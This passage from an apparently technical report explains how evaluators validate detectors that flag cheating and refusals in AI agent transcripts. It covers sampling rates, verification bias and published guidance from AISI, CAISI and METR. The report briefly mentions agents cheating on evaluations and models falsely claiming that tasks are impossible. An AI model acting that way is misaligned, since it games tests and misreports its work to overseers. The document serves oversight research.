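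If the evaluator saved the detector's scores, the reviewers can get the same precision by reading fewer runs. Suppose 500 of the unflagged runs scored just below the threshold, and the reviewers expect 20% of those to involve cheating, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The best plan is to read about 84 of those 500 and 377 of the 9,000. The total, 461, is about a third fewer than they would need to read without the scores.

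The evaluator must record the two sampling rates, because anyone who treated the 461 labels as one random sample would estimate more than twice the true number of missed cases.

Small samples need extra care when missed cases are rare. If 2% of the unflagged runs are missed cases and reviewers read only 100, there is a 13% chance that they find none. The usual formula would then give a standard error of zero. Opoku and Banahene found a milder form of this problem in their own kind of audit, where the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 91% of the time when 50 of 1,000 items were sampled and few items showed any difference between wordings. Exact intervals for proportions are safer when cases are this rare.

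### What the published guidance recommends

In April 2026, Dubois and colleagues from UK AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations published a guide to log analysis. They recommend testing a detector on transcripts with trusted labels, chosen to include passes and failures, clear and uncertain cases, and every category the detector can assign. If the detector reports only positive cases, people should also read a sample of the transcripts it didn't report. Ideally, the human reviewers should not see the detector's verdicts. When the model behind the detector changes, the evaluator has to test the whole set-up again, so the log should name the version that produced each label.

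Choosing transcripts by category is a good way to find a detector's weaknesses, but the results also need weighting before anyone uses them to correct a published score.

In the guide's example, a refusal detector agreed with the trusted labels on 99.0% of 400 transcripts. The researchers then noticed that some models gave up and claimed the task was impossible. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the detector with the validation set again. Any improvement on that set may be overstated, because they had used it to rewrite the definition. A fresh set of transcripts would give a fairer test.

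CAISI's advice comes from its search for cheating. It warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour, and it combines the scores of its reader models to reduce the effect of occasional errors by any one model. The models made fewer mistakes when given the intended solution and clear rules. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, and it recommends storing the human labels for later tests. But labels from this stage would come mostly from flagged transcripts, which brings back verification bias.

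Dubois and colleagues are open about how little evidence there is for some of this advice. They say that much current knowledge comes from informal experiments, and they list several questions that still need proper study:

- How many labelled transcripts does it take to validate a detector?
- How much less reliable do detectors become on long transcripts?
- How much do a detector's labels change when it reads the same transcript again?
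- What is the best way to log an agent's actions?

For their example, they chose to label 25% of the transcripts, following METR's practice with MALT. A percentage is a poor way to set the sample size, because precision depends on the number of true cases and non-cases in the sample. If 5% of runs contain a refusal, a quarter of 400 transcripts would include about five with a refusal, while a quarter of 10,000 would include about 125.

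Evaluators can partly test how transcript length affects their own detector by measuring its error rates separately on short and long transcripts. They can also partly test its repeatability by running it twice on a random subset of transcripts. If the two runs often disagree, the detector is unreliable, but its labels can still be wrong when the runs agree.

Official standards are also at an early stage. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on a draft guide until March 2026, says consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* calls for shared methods and tools. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to the CAISI draft and a METR protocol, among other sources.

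### The price of a fuller record

Full transcripts can contain personal data, working exploits or answers to private test questions, and developers may want to keep their methods secret. Evaluators who remove sensitive text, as Dubois and colleagues advise, should still keep the run's entry, with its outcome and stop reason.

Most of the fields in the table contain no transcript text, so evaluators can often share them when they can't share the transcripts. But a list of dangerous requests that got past a filter, for example, could help an attacker, so it may be better to publish totals for groups of tasks.

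Where secrecy rules out sharing transcripts, CAISI suggests publishing the test settings and the method of review, or the transcripts for a representative subset of tasks. Settings and methods help readers judge a score but don't let them recalculate it. If evaluators also published the number of passes, failures and missing outcomes for each level of difficulty and each stop reason, readers could calculate bounds and reweight the results themselves. Searching for a form of cheating that nobody had looked for at the time would still require the full transcripts and an independent reviewer with permission to read them.
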